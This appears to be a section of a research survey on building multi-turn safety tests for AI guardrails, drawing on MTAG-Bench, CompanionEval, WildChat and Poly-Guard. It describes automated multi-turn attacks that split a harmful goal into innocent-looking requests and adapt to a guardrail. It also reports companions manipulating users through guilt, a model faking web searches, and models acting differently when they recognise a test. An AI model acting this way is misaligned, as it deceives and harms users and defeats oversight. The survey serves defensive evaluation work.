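| Part of MTAG-Bench | Unsafe | Benign | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive requests | 516 | 516 | Training and testing |
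| Requests written in advance | 701 | 701 | Training and testing |
| Extra conversations (1,146 in all) | – | – | Training only |
| Hard benign conversations | 0 | 587 | Testing only |

Every benign conversation in the first two rows is paired with an unsafe one, so these rows don't include the independent pool. Conversations in these rows average almost nine requests each, about twice as many as the printed example from Pham and colleagues.

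Live generation changes how conversations are labeled here. A sequence that the authoring model wrote as adversarial counts as unsafe only if the target misbehaves. If an adaptive attack fails, Subramanian and colleagues do not relabel the conversation as benign, because the user was still trying to cause harm.

A live target also lets a builder rerun a conversation with one thing changed. Subramanian and colleagues replaced a suspicious request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the discussion so far, kept the user's other messages and let the target answer afresh. If the unsafe score fell by at least 0.40, they took this as strong evidence that the original request had contributed to the failure. They discarded any trial in which an unedited rerun did not reproduce the original conversation exactly. They found such evidence in 632 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations. For most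 of the others, the unsafe label rests on a judge model alone, and human annotators agreed with those labels much less often.

Such exact repetition requires special settings. In a separate experiment with sampled replies, Subramanian and colleagues regenerated the later part of 182 unsafe test conversations from the original requests, and the original judge called the final reply unsafe in only 99. Part of the gap may be because the unsafe reply was not always the last one. Still, a stored transcript is only one sample of the target's possible replies, and a builder has to generate several to learn how typical it is.

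The more serious weakness is that each corpus uses only one target model, and both models are modest by the standards of late 2026. A guardrail could do well on MTAG-Bench only because it recognises how Llama-3-8B fails. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend a wider range of targets and judges.

### When the target rarely fails

Builders choose weak targets because they produce unsafe conversations more often. In CompanionEval, GPT-5.6 Luna misbehaved in only 1.24% of one-turn conversations, even though the simulator was trying to provoke it. At that rate, a builder would need about 8,000 attempts to collect 100 unsafe conversations. With seven turns, the rate rose to 5.39%, which would still require about 1,900 attempts.

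The alternative is to search harder, as Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) did with GPT-5.2 to build the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset in *One Turn Too Late*. Their simulated attacker spreads a harmful objective over several requests that each look innocent. At every turn, it writes several candidate requests and sends them all to the target. A judge then checks whether the conversation, including the new reply, contains enough information for a capable person to carry out the objective. If it does, the search stops. If the target refuses or says nothing useful, the attacker goes back and tries a more promising branch.

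Shen and colleagues started from 200 harmful and 200 benign seeds in each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign seeds use the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones but have a harmless purpose. They ran each seed 20 times, producing 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign dialogues in total.

The label in this dataset is the first turn at which the accumulated information is enough to cause harm. This label differs slightly from the onset turn, because no single reply has to be bad. The label also depends on the replies, as in the former colleague example, where the same four requests led to one safe conversation and one unsafe one.

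Existing guardrails did badly on the dialogues, although they received the conversation history and the new reply. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, let through 99.8% of the harmful conversations. Qwen3Guard let through 78.8% and wrongly stopped 13.7% of the benign ones. TurnGate, a small guardrail that Shen and colleagues trained on their own data, let through 17.7% of the harmful conversations and wrongly stopped 16.6% of the benign ones. It intervened at exactly the right turn in 41.4% of harmful conversations and too early in almost as many.

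Shen and colleagues argue that a guardrail needs the assistant's replies to do this well, but their results for untrained monitors are more mixed. A GPT-5.2 monitor given the replies missed 78.7% of harmful conversations, while one given only the user's requests missed 41.2%. The monitor with the replies did raise fewer false alarms (17.4% against 35.2%). The two monitors also received different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replies, but having them is clearly not enough by itself.

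The search keeps only the path that worked, so each harmful transcript omits the branches where the target refused. A conversation in an ordinary chat window would usually include some refusals, unless the person edited their messages or started again. The 8,000 harmful dialogues also come from only 400 objectives, so they are less varied than 8,000 dialogues with separate objectives would be. However, Shen and colleagues kept all runs from one seed in the same part of the data, so a guardrail is not trained on the objectives used to test it.

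TurnGate, trained on conversations with GPT-5.2, reduced the success of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro without further training. This partly addresses the worry about depending on one target.

The same set-up can include the guardrail, so that the attacker learns when a reply has been blocked and looks for a way around it. Stored transcripts can't test this. Attacks on a target protected by TurnGate succeeded 26% of the time after one round of five attempts, and just under 68% after five rounds. A guardrail's recall on a fixed set of conversations is therefore weak evidence of how well it holds up against someone who keeps trying.

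### Whose replies fill the history

The case for live generation depends largely on the idea that an assistant's earlier replies change its later ones. If they didn't, a builder could script the first five replies and use a live model only for the sixth. Two experiments from 2026 tested this idea by removing the earlier replies.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave models 627 tasks, including maths problems, code and database queries, revealing each one piece by piece over several turns. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the same model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.013 to 0.041).

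That average is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. The score rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions, but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. Four of the models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

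The shorter history does not seem to explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacements.

Li and colleagues then chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and edited one reply at a time. Of these conversations, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Most replies made no difference, though, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation hardly predicted its effect. Some of the improvement would have come from any second attempt. In a control with 40 conversations from one model, the average gain over a plain rerun was 0.085. The results were also rather unstable. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential edits,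 only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 answer 729 requests from 150 real, logged conversations. A judge model found that 104 of the answers (14.3%) had carried over something unhelpful from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or a misreading of the task. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated encyclopaedia text of the same length, all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause the problem, but weaker evidence about how much harm earlier replies do, because the replacement also removed any mistakes that could have been carried over.

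It also matters which model wrote the earlier replies. In Huang and colleagues' main comparisons, those replies came from the chat logs, so the models were continuing conversations that other models had begun. Omitting the replies made the answers modestly worse. When the history contained each model's own replies instead, omitting them often made no difference.

Neither experiment measured safety. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) did, using simulated conversations up to 101 messages long. The share of safe replies kept falling as conversations went on, even though the simulated user's own messages became safer. The proposed explanation is that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies all remain in the context, and that an assistant that has begun to go along with a harmful aim is more likely to continue. This is plausible, but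 the design can't separate the effect of the assistant's earlier replies from that of the user's earlier requests. Replacing only the replies with neutral text, as Li and colleagues did, would separate them.

The evidence is enough to make invented conversation histories suspect in a guardrail test. If a generator writes four careful assistant replies and then a reckless fifth, it may have produced a conversation that no real model would.

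### Harm without an attacker

Most people who talk to an AI companion mean no harm, like the driver with the tall vehicle in *DailySafe*. Conversations like these are hard to script because the builder can't start from a bad request and work out what a bad answer would be. The harm may lie in how the assistant treats the user over time.

CompanionEval covers 13 categories of such behaviour, taken from earlier research. Nine are fairly familiar: sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression, false information, verbal abuse, hate speech, substance abuse, self-harm and suicide, and privacy violations. The other four concern the relationship itself: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Liao and colleagues divided the 13 into 135 specific behaviours to test for.

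Liao and colleagues built their simulated users from a list of 23 attributes, such as age, occupation, mood and number of close friends. Combining the relevant values produced 39,000 candidate users. GPT-4o removed contradictory ones, such as a married schoolchild, which left 20,725. The researchers sampled 100 of these for each category. For each user, GPT-4o then wrote a suitable companion character and a two-sentence scenario in which something has just happened to the user, who turns to the companion and says something that might bring out the behaviour in question. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users.

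Averaged over the ten targets, the share of unsafe conversations grew with length:

| Turns | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

In the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 83.6% of first failures came after the first reply, so one-turn tests would have missed them. But a longer conversation also gives the assistant more chances to fail. About 16% of first failures occurred at turn 1, 40% at turns 2 and 3 together, 28% at turns 4 and 5, and 16% at turns 6 and 7. The risk of a first failure peaked early and then declined. Later turns still added to the total, but these figures don't show that the companions became steadily more dangerous.

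Calling this harm without an attacker is only partly accurate, because although the user in the story has no bad intentions, the simulator's instructions name the behaviour to bring out and tell it to apply pressure. The rates show what a persistent user can draw out of a companion, and they probably overstate what would happen in a lonely user's ordinary conversations. They also depend heavily on which model plays the user. On a sample of 130 settings with three targets, the unsafe rate was 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 5.1% with GPT-4o mini. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it exposed the most failures. They left out of the results 819 of the 52,000 conversations (1.6%) that Gemini's own safety filter had cut short, and these may well be among the worst.

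CompanionEval complicates the advice to make both safe and unsafe replies sound engaged. Kang and colleagues treat an engaged tone as a way to hide the label, but in a companion that tone can be part of the harm. The benchmark's definition of manipulation includes making the user feel guilty or jealous, testing the user's loyalty and withdrawing affection. For example, a companion might tell a user how lonely it will be if she goes out tonight, and the message works because it is warm, attentive and on topic. A safe companion has to stay warm without using that warmth to pressure the user, because a curt refusal, the standard safe reply in easy tests, might also count as unsafe here under the benchmark's definition of disregard, which includes dismissing a user's distress.

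Models that do well on ordinary safety tests can still get this wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall unsafe rate, 3.8% averaged over the four lengths, but its rate for infidelity was 27%. Guardrails did even worse on the relationship categories. Liao and colleagues gave several guardrails the benchmark's policy and asked them to name the category of each unsafe reply. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of zero on all four relationship categories, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored zero on disregard and manipulation. CompanionGuard, which Liao and colleagues trained on conversations cut at the first unsafe reply, averaged an F1 of 56 out of 100 across the four categories but scored only 24 on disregard.

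## The case for using conversations that people held

Live generation gives a test real replies, but a language model still plays the user, and the results in CompanionEval depended heavily on which model played that role. Conversations held by people avoid this problem because nobody has to guess what a user would type.

Real users are also messier than scripted ones. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, contains vague requests, spelling mistakes, switches between languages and abrupt changes of subject. One user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then in the next message wanted code for a web page that splits a shared cost. Pham and colleagues instructed their generator to make every message move the conversation along. A guardrail that scores whole conversations has to determine whether the first message still matters after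 the second, and tidy dialogues rarely test this. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that simulated customer service conversations were also substantially longer than real ones.

Records of actual use can also show how often unsafe conversations happen. A builder who orders 100 unsafe conversations, or searches until an attack works, doesn't learn this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. About 35 times per 100,000 sampled conversations, for instance, GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

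Human conversations come from people hired to provoke a chatbot and from logs of ordinary use. The hired people elicit many unsafe replies, but their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users get such replies. Researchers can measure that frequency from the logs, though these contain few unsafe replies of any particular kind.

### Testers paid to provoke a chatbot

Researchers collected early adversarial safety data without using a chatbot. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 scheme called "build it, break it, fix it", in which crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that a classifier would wrongly pass as harmless, and researchers then retrained the classifier on those messages. The scheme produced 16,000 examples, but people wrote all of them, so the classifier was never trained on a chatbot's bad replies.

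Xu and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, instead had crowdworkers chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and for unsafe ones they estimated how much of the population would object. Three other annotators then checked the labels.

The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages, or seven turns as this report counts them. About 40% of all messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those, so roughly a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive. A builder would get a much smaller share from a well-trained assistant today. However, in more than 42% of the conversations, the workers wrote at least three unsafe messages or probing questions, so a guardrail could learn to react to a hostile user instead of judging the reply.

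Google used a broader version of this method for its dialogue model LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, collected 8,000 safety conversations, each lasting five to ten exchanges. The testers were a mix of employees, volunteers and crowdworkers, all in the United States. They signed a consent form, which warned them that the bot had no safety filters. Each session had one of three aims:

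- In natural conversations, testers could talk about anything.
- In sensitive conversations, they opened with a topic they considered controversial or uncomfortable.
- In adversarial conversations, they tried to provoke unsafe statements.

Testers marked unsafe replies as they went, and other crowdworkers then rated every reply against a list of safety rules. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of three raters cleared it on every rule. Conversations like the sensitive ones would be useful in guardrail tests, because they can produce safe replies on difficult subjects without a hostile user. For the final test, though, Thoppilan and colleagues held out 1,166 conversations, all of them adversarial. They had the model write the next reply in each, so even this early test added a new reply to a conversation that a person had held.

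Google promised participants not to release this data, so other researchers can't test a guardrail on it. The labels would also need revision, because LaMDA's rules prohibited advice on taxes, loans and medical issues, which many assistants now give routinely.

Simulated attackers, such as the one Shen and colleagues built, now do much of the work that crowdworkers did, but human testing continues. Williams and colleagues describe current pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, manually written prompts and difficult prompts from real traffic. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are requests from real users that made an earlier model misbehave.

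### Logs of ordinary use

Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for the transcripts. Users did not need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm separately that the researchers could publish their conversations. The first full release covers April 2023 through April 2024 and has 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten.

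ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post on a website of the same name. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a similar, newer collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, gathered from public links found through the Internet Archive. It runs to October 2025, but 72% of it comes from ChatGPT and only 946 conversations come from Claude.

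*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is smaller and has human labels. It is a sample of 10,166 messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. An automatic tool first set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic (roughly, abusive, sexual or otherwise offensive), and four researchers labelled the rest. Although the messages come from real conversations, ToxicChat is a test of single prompts, since it covers only the first exchange and labels the user's message.

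| Source | How researchers obtained it | Items | Average turns | Toxic user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (2024 release) | Free access in return for logs | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | 6.05% |
| ShareGPT | Conversations users posted | 94,145 | 3.5 | 0.16% |
| ShareChat | Public links on five platforms | 142,808 | 4.6 | 2.9% |
| ToxicChat | Messages to a public demo | 10,166 | 1 | 7.10% |

The rates in the last column are based on OpenAI's moderation tool, except for ToxicChat, which people labeled. WildChat's rate is almost 40 times ShareGPT's, although both contain conversations with ChatGPT. A log therefore shows how often something happens on one service, among the people it attracted and in the conversations they were willing to share, rather than how often it happens with chatbots in general.

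The people missing from a dataset depend on how researchers collected it. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared the link on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues expect those communities to be overrepresented. They also think anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own name. *WildVis* (2024) also found a distinct cluster of users writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. ShareGPT and ShareChat omit conversations that users would not want others to read, which probably include many of the most useful ones for a safety test. ToxicChat is more than 99% English. None of the four datasets is a good sample of children, employees using a company's assistant, or people who talk to an AI companion every night.

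Real wording still makes a difference. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation tool at the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages. Lin and colleagues trained a small classifier on half of ToxicChat, and it reached an F1 of 0.72 on the other half. The same classifier reached at most 0.52 when trained on any of six older toxicity datasets. Harmful messages look different on social media and in chatbot conversations because people tend to post opinions on social media but give a chatbot questions and instructions.

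### Eudaimonia: finding late failures in WildChat

Anyone who wants real conversations that go wrong partway through has to search for them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eudaimonia* for social harms, such as a chatbot that encourages dependence or lets a user believe it is human. They wrote a code of conduct for chatbots with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. The benchmark includes nine of its requirements, among them rules against flattery, claims to have feelings, invented personal history and "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted.

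For the multi-turn part, they looked for conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one broke a requirement. They started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations, kept the English ones and removed duplicates. A series of increasingly capable models then judged what remained:

| Selection step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| First message is casual chat | 560,969 |
| Two to five turns, with a clean first reply | 55,207 |
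| A later message is also casual chat | 5,314 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash finds a violation in a later reply | 1,789 |
| GPT-4o-mini confirms it | 348 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 confirms it | 236 |
| The researchers accept it on review | 229 |

Only 0.4% of the 55,207 conversations remained after filtering, but this isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT breaks the code. The filter for casual chat rejected over 90% of second messages, mostly because it treated follow-up questions as requests for information. Once it rejected a message, Huang and colleagues stopped examining that conversation. If a user chatted, asked a factual question and then confided something painful, the pipeline would have stopped before the third message. It discards many of the changes of subject that make real conversations valuable.

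The 229 conversations initially gave 273 checks, each pairing a conversation with a requirement that ChatGPT had broken. Since other assistants fail in other ways, Huang and colleagues had three more models answer every turn and added any requirement that one of them broke, which brought the total to 728. Engagement hooks accounted for 126 of the original 273 checks and flattery for 67. These are fairly mild failures, and the researchers do not claim that a single such reply harms anyone.

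They then gave 16 models the real conversation up to each user message and collected a new reply each time. A model failed a check if any of its replies in the conversation broke the requirement. Grok-4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of checks and at least one check in 39% of conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0% of checks, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 42.6% and Qwen3-32B, the worst, failed 68.5%.

The benchmark's larger part tests only the reply to an opening message. Models ranked similarly on this part and the multi-turn part, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 15 models, but there were exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from sixth place to 14th, failing 30.8% of the opening checks and 64.7% of the multi-turn ones. Its failure rate rose partly because the multi-turn checks cover more replies, as in CompanionEval. The number of replies less easily explains its fall in rank, which came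 mainly from flattery and imitation of casual human speech.

Eudaimonia tests assistants, but the same search could supply a guardrail test with real dialogues that become unsafe late in the conversation. After screening tens of thousands of conversations, however, a builder would have only 229 unsafe examples, with hardly any for some of the nine requirements. For example, only two of the original 273 checks involve a failure to disclose that the chatbot is an AI.

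### What real conversations cost

Privacy is the most obvious drawback. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) note in *Penny for Your Prompts* that people tell chatbots intimate things expecting privacy. Companies often can't publish their logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), for example, analyses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that cannot be released. Consent is also less clear for shared links than for WildChat, because someone who sends friends a link has not necessarily agreed to be in a research dataset.

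Removing personal details to protect users can make real conversations less useful for testing guardrails. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from WildChat. If an assistant had given a user a former colleague's phone number, the published log should no longer contain it, and a guardrail would have little evidence that the reply was unsafe. Conversations about invented people are probably better for testing rules about personal information.

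Cleaning also makes unsafe examples scarcer. The open release of WildChat that Eudaimonia uses leaves out conversations that a moderation tool flagged as toxic. The original data has many more unsafe examples, but 88.5% of its toxic user messages are sexual, so it contains little about fraud or weapons. The original data is also less varied than its size suggests. One prompt for getting around safety training appears 3,903 times but was sent by only 211 users, who copied it from the internet.

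Conversation logs also become outdated. About three quarters of the conversations in the 2024 release of WildChat are with GPT-3.5. Replies in WildChat average 441 tokens, compared with the 1,115 that Yan and colleagues report for ShareChat, so a guardrail tested on WildChat gets much shorter replies than many current assistants write. Models also change quickly, and the share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after a single OpenAI update in June 2023. Newer releases of the dataset, which run to July 2025, only partly fix this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only the data from before September 2024 because of huge later spikes in traffic, much of which did not look like conversation.

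Once a log is public, developers can train on it. Vicuna's developers trained it on ShareGPT, and Zhao and colleagues trained a chatbot on WildChat to show that the data was useful for training. A guardrail built on such a model may therefore be tested on conversations the model was trained on. Huang and colleagues keep their multi-turn selection and its labels secret for this reason, but the conversations are still in the public WildChat data.

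Finally, people may behave differently when they know that researchers will read what they write. Yan and colleagues make this objection to WildChat and argue that conversations shared afterwards are more authentic. The objection is reasonable, but the toxicity rates don't fit it very well. If observation made people more polite, WildChat's users, who had agreed to publication in advance, should have been less toxic than ShareChat's, but their toxicity rate was about twice as high. Anonymity and the choice of what to share seem to matter more than knowing that one is observed.

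### Starting from a real conversation

Some of these costs fall if a builder keeps the human part of a conversation and generates the rest. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method has five steps:

1. They pick a user message at random from recent traffic and delete everything after it.
2. The model awaiting release writes the next reply.
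3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A judge model with fixed instructions counts each known kind, which gives a forecast of how common it will be.
5. After the release, the same judge examines real traffic to check the forecast.

Regenerating the replies in real conversations replaces outdated replies with current ones and keeps the mix of requests realistic. It also makes the test harder to recognise, which matters because an assistant that has recognised a test may give replies that users rarely get. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary benchmarks as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for regenerated conversations was close to that for real ones.

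The forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for the fake web searches, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product.

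Using another model's earlier replies caused less trouble than the *TurnFlow* experiments might suggest. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The earlier replies came from GPT-5.2, a closely related model, which probably helped. Verdicts can also change while the overall rate stays stable, as happened in *TurnFlow*, so this result is less reassuring for a test that needs every conversation to be plausible.

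Outside researchers can do the same with WildChat. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But the private data excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, people who opted out of having their data used, and anyone using the Temporary Chat setting, which people may well choose for sensitive subjects.

Random sampling also misses rare harms. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a cheap filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, and annotators read 1,000 from each group. If they find 200 unsafe conversations in the risky group and one in the other, the estimated overall rate is

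0.01 × 0.200 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003,

or about three in a thousand. The test now has 201 unsafe conversations, where an ordinary sample of 2,000 would have had about six. But the single unsafe conversation outside the risky group accounts for a third of the estimate, so the result depends heavily on what the filter misses.

Regenerating one reply cannot show how the user would have reacted to it, so Huang and colleagues continued conversations with a simulated user. They took 90 opening messages, half of them real and half rewritten from real ones, had three models answer, and used a small language model as the user for three more exchanges. A later reply broke a requirement in 82% of cases where the first reply had already broken it, and in 46% of cases where the first reply had not. The opening and its subject come from a person, but the later user messages have the weaknesses of a simulation.

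Rewriting real messages takes even less work. Of the 969 opening messages in Eudaimonia, 322 are exactly as users typed them. Models rewrote the other 647 from real messages that had narrowly missed selection, making a violation more likely while keeping the topic and tone. When seven people had to pick the real message from pairs of one real and one rewritten message, they were right 29% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The participants could apparently tell the messages apart but took the rewritten ones for the real ones, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are indistinguishable. The result suggests that human judges are a poor check on whether generated messages resemble what users type.

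## Is a dialogue harder for a guardrail to judge than a single prompt?

Dialogues may be harder to judge than single prompts because a user can spread a harmful aim over several requests that each look acceptable. But a dialogue also contains the assistant's replies, and a harmful reply is better evidence than a request for harmful content. Mishra and colleagues designed their work around the difficulty of judging dialogues, while Kang and colleagues found that most guardrails scored higher on conversations than on single requests. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used conversations of different lengths and gave the guardrails different parts of them.

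### Harm spread over several turns

Mishra and colleagues give the name "conversational risk accumulation" to harm that builds up over a conversation, and they define it formally. Let S = (t₁, …, tₙ) be a conversation of n turns, and let y(S) = 1 if the conversation as a whole violates the policy. The score g(tᵢ), between 0 and 1, rates the risk of turn i from that turn alone. The score G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) rates the same turn but also uses the earlier ones. With alarm thresholds τ for g and θ for G, a conversation shows risk accumulation if:

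1. y(S) = 1, so the conversation is unsafe.
2. max g(tᵢ) < τ, so no turn scored alone sets off an alarm.
3. Some score G exists with max G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ, so a score that uses the history does set one off.

The unsafe four-turn version of the former colleague example fits this definition. Scored separately, the turns might get 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.10, because an exchange about which street to write on an envelope looks harmless. A score based on the conversation so far, including the unanswered messages and the two named streets, might rise to 0.80 at the last turn. If the threshold is 0.5 for both methods, only the score based on the whole conversation would raise an alarm.

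The definition has two weaknesses. First, a score G that always equals 1 meets the third condition for every conversation, so the definition also needs G to stay below θ on most safe conversations. Second, the second condition depends on the turn-level filter as well as on how the conversation is built. If the filter misses an openly harmful request, that conversation also counts as risk accumulation, though it would not with a better filter.

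Mishra and colleagues list five ways for risk to accumulate. Their example of facts that together identify a person is one, and the other four are:

- **Fragmentation:** the user splits a prohibited procedure into questions that each have an acceptable answer.
- **Behavioral conditioning:** the user keeps rephrasing a restricted request and rewards partial help, until the assistant gives more.
- **Intent drift:** routine help turns into harmful help through small changes of subject.
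- **Context poisoning:** the user plants misleading instructions early on, and later replies rely on them.

How hard such conversations are for a guardrail depends heavily on whether it receives the whole text. Mishra and colleagues gave complete generated transcripts of eight turns to three models without training them for the task: GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge, a small Llama Guard 3 and a small Qwen3Guard. All three reached an AUROC of about 1.0, meaning they ranked almost every unsafe conversation above almost every safe one. The same dialogues were hard for a filter that scores each turn separately.

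Not every model did as well on conversations written by people. In a set of 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless conversations, each with three user messages, Qwen3Guard still reached 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so some may be easy to tell apart by subject alone, which makes Llama Guard 3's low score more striking.

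A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Llama Guard 3 also had access to the conversation history, but it missed almost all the harmful conversations that Shen and colleagues collected from a live model.

### What a reply adds

The main evidence that conversations are easier comes from two of *Poly-Guard*'s domains, code generation and cybersecurity. Kang and colleagues left out five of their 19 guardrails because their F1 was below 0.1. Of the other 14, 12 in code generation and 13 in cybersecurity scored higher on conversations than on single statements and instructions. The average improvement in F1 was over 5%. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the richer context and recommend testing guardrails on full conversations instead of only the latest message.

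The code domain shows why seeing the reply can help a guardrail so much. In the insecure-code part, a generator writes a function with a hidden vulnerability, along with an instruction that would lead another model to write the same function. The instruction must not contain words such as "unsafe", "weak" or even "secure". A request for a login function, for example, is harmless, and the flaw is in the code that the model returns. A guardrail that receives only the request therefore has almost no evidence of the flaw.

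This is weak evidence about longer dialogues, because the procedures that Kang and colleagues print for code produce one instruction and one piece of code, a one-turn conversation. When they describe the comparison, they also don't say that the conversations and the single requests cover the same cases. If the conversations contained more blatant violations, scores would rise even if the format made no difference.

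### The same requests with and without a reply

The finance results in *Poly-Guard*'s appendix are a better test, because Kang and colleagues ran the guardrails twice on the same requests, once with the request alone and once with o4-mini's reply added. Most guardrails did worse with the reply. Twelve of the 19 had an F1 above 0.2 on the requests from each of the five finance policy documents, which gives 60 comparisons, and F1 fell in 44 of them.

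The largest set is based on a report by FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States. On this set, the average F1 of the 12 guardrails fell from 0.60 to 0.45. Six of them show how differently guardrails react to a reply:

| Guardrail | F1, request → with reply | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.83 → 0.13 | 75.4% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 0.1% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 0.74 → 0.60 | 59.3% → 42.8% | 0% → 0% |
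| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.71 → 0.66 | 55.7% → 49.8% | 0.8% → 0.6% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 0.63 → 0.67 | 45.8% → 75.3% | 0.3% → 51.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 0.47 → 0.55 | 44.8% → 59.6% | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 0.47 → 0.51 | 34.5% → 35.2% | 11.5% → 2.7% |

Of the three guardrails in the table whose F1 rose, only Amazon's clearly got better, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Aegis Defensive scored higher only because it flagged far more conversations, including half of the safe ones. Flagging every item in this balanced set would give the same F1. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged safe and unsafe conversations at almost the same rate, which is no better than guessing.

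Granite Guardian's sharp drop in scores may look worse than it is, because some conversations labelled unsafe probably contain careful, harmless answers from o4-mini. If Granite Guardian judged the reply, passing those conversations may have been correct. WildGuard's scores hardly changed, perhaps because it still classified conversations mainly by the request. The comparison therefore mixes whether the user asked for something harmful with whether the assistant provided it.

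*Poly-Guard*'s main results do not show this drop because its overall finance scores are averages for the requests alone. Granite Guardian has the highest overall finance score, 0.90, but its F1 on the five sets of finance conversations was between 0.13 and 0.26. The overall score would therefore mislead anyone choosing a guardrail to check an assistant's replies.

### Four things that change in a dialogue

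Moving from a prompt to a dialogue changes several things at once:

- **More evidence.** The replies show what the assistant did, and not only what the user wanted.
- **Scattered evidence.** The guardrail may have to connect a fact from one turn with a question from another.
- **Longer input.** The sentences that matter are a smaller share of the text.
- **Repeated checks.** A guardrail that runs at every turn has a new chance of a false alarm each time.

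The gains in code come mainly from the extra evidence. Risk accumulation, by definition, involves scattered evidence. The finance comparison adds evidence and length together, so a lower score could come from the content of the reply or from the extra text. Repeated checks don't affect any of *Poly-Guard*'s results, since each item gets a single verdict.

### How false alarms add up

If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of safe turns, and its errors at different turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe conversation of 20 turns is

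1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

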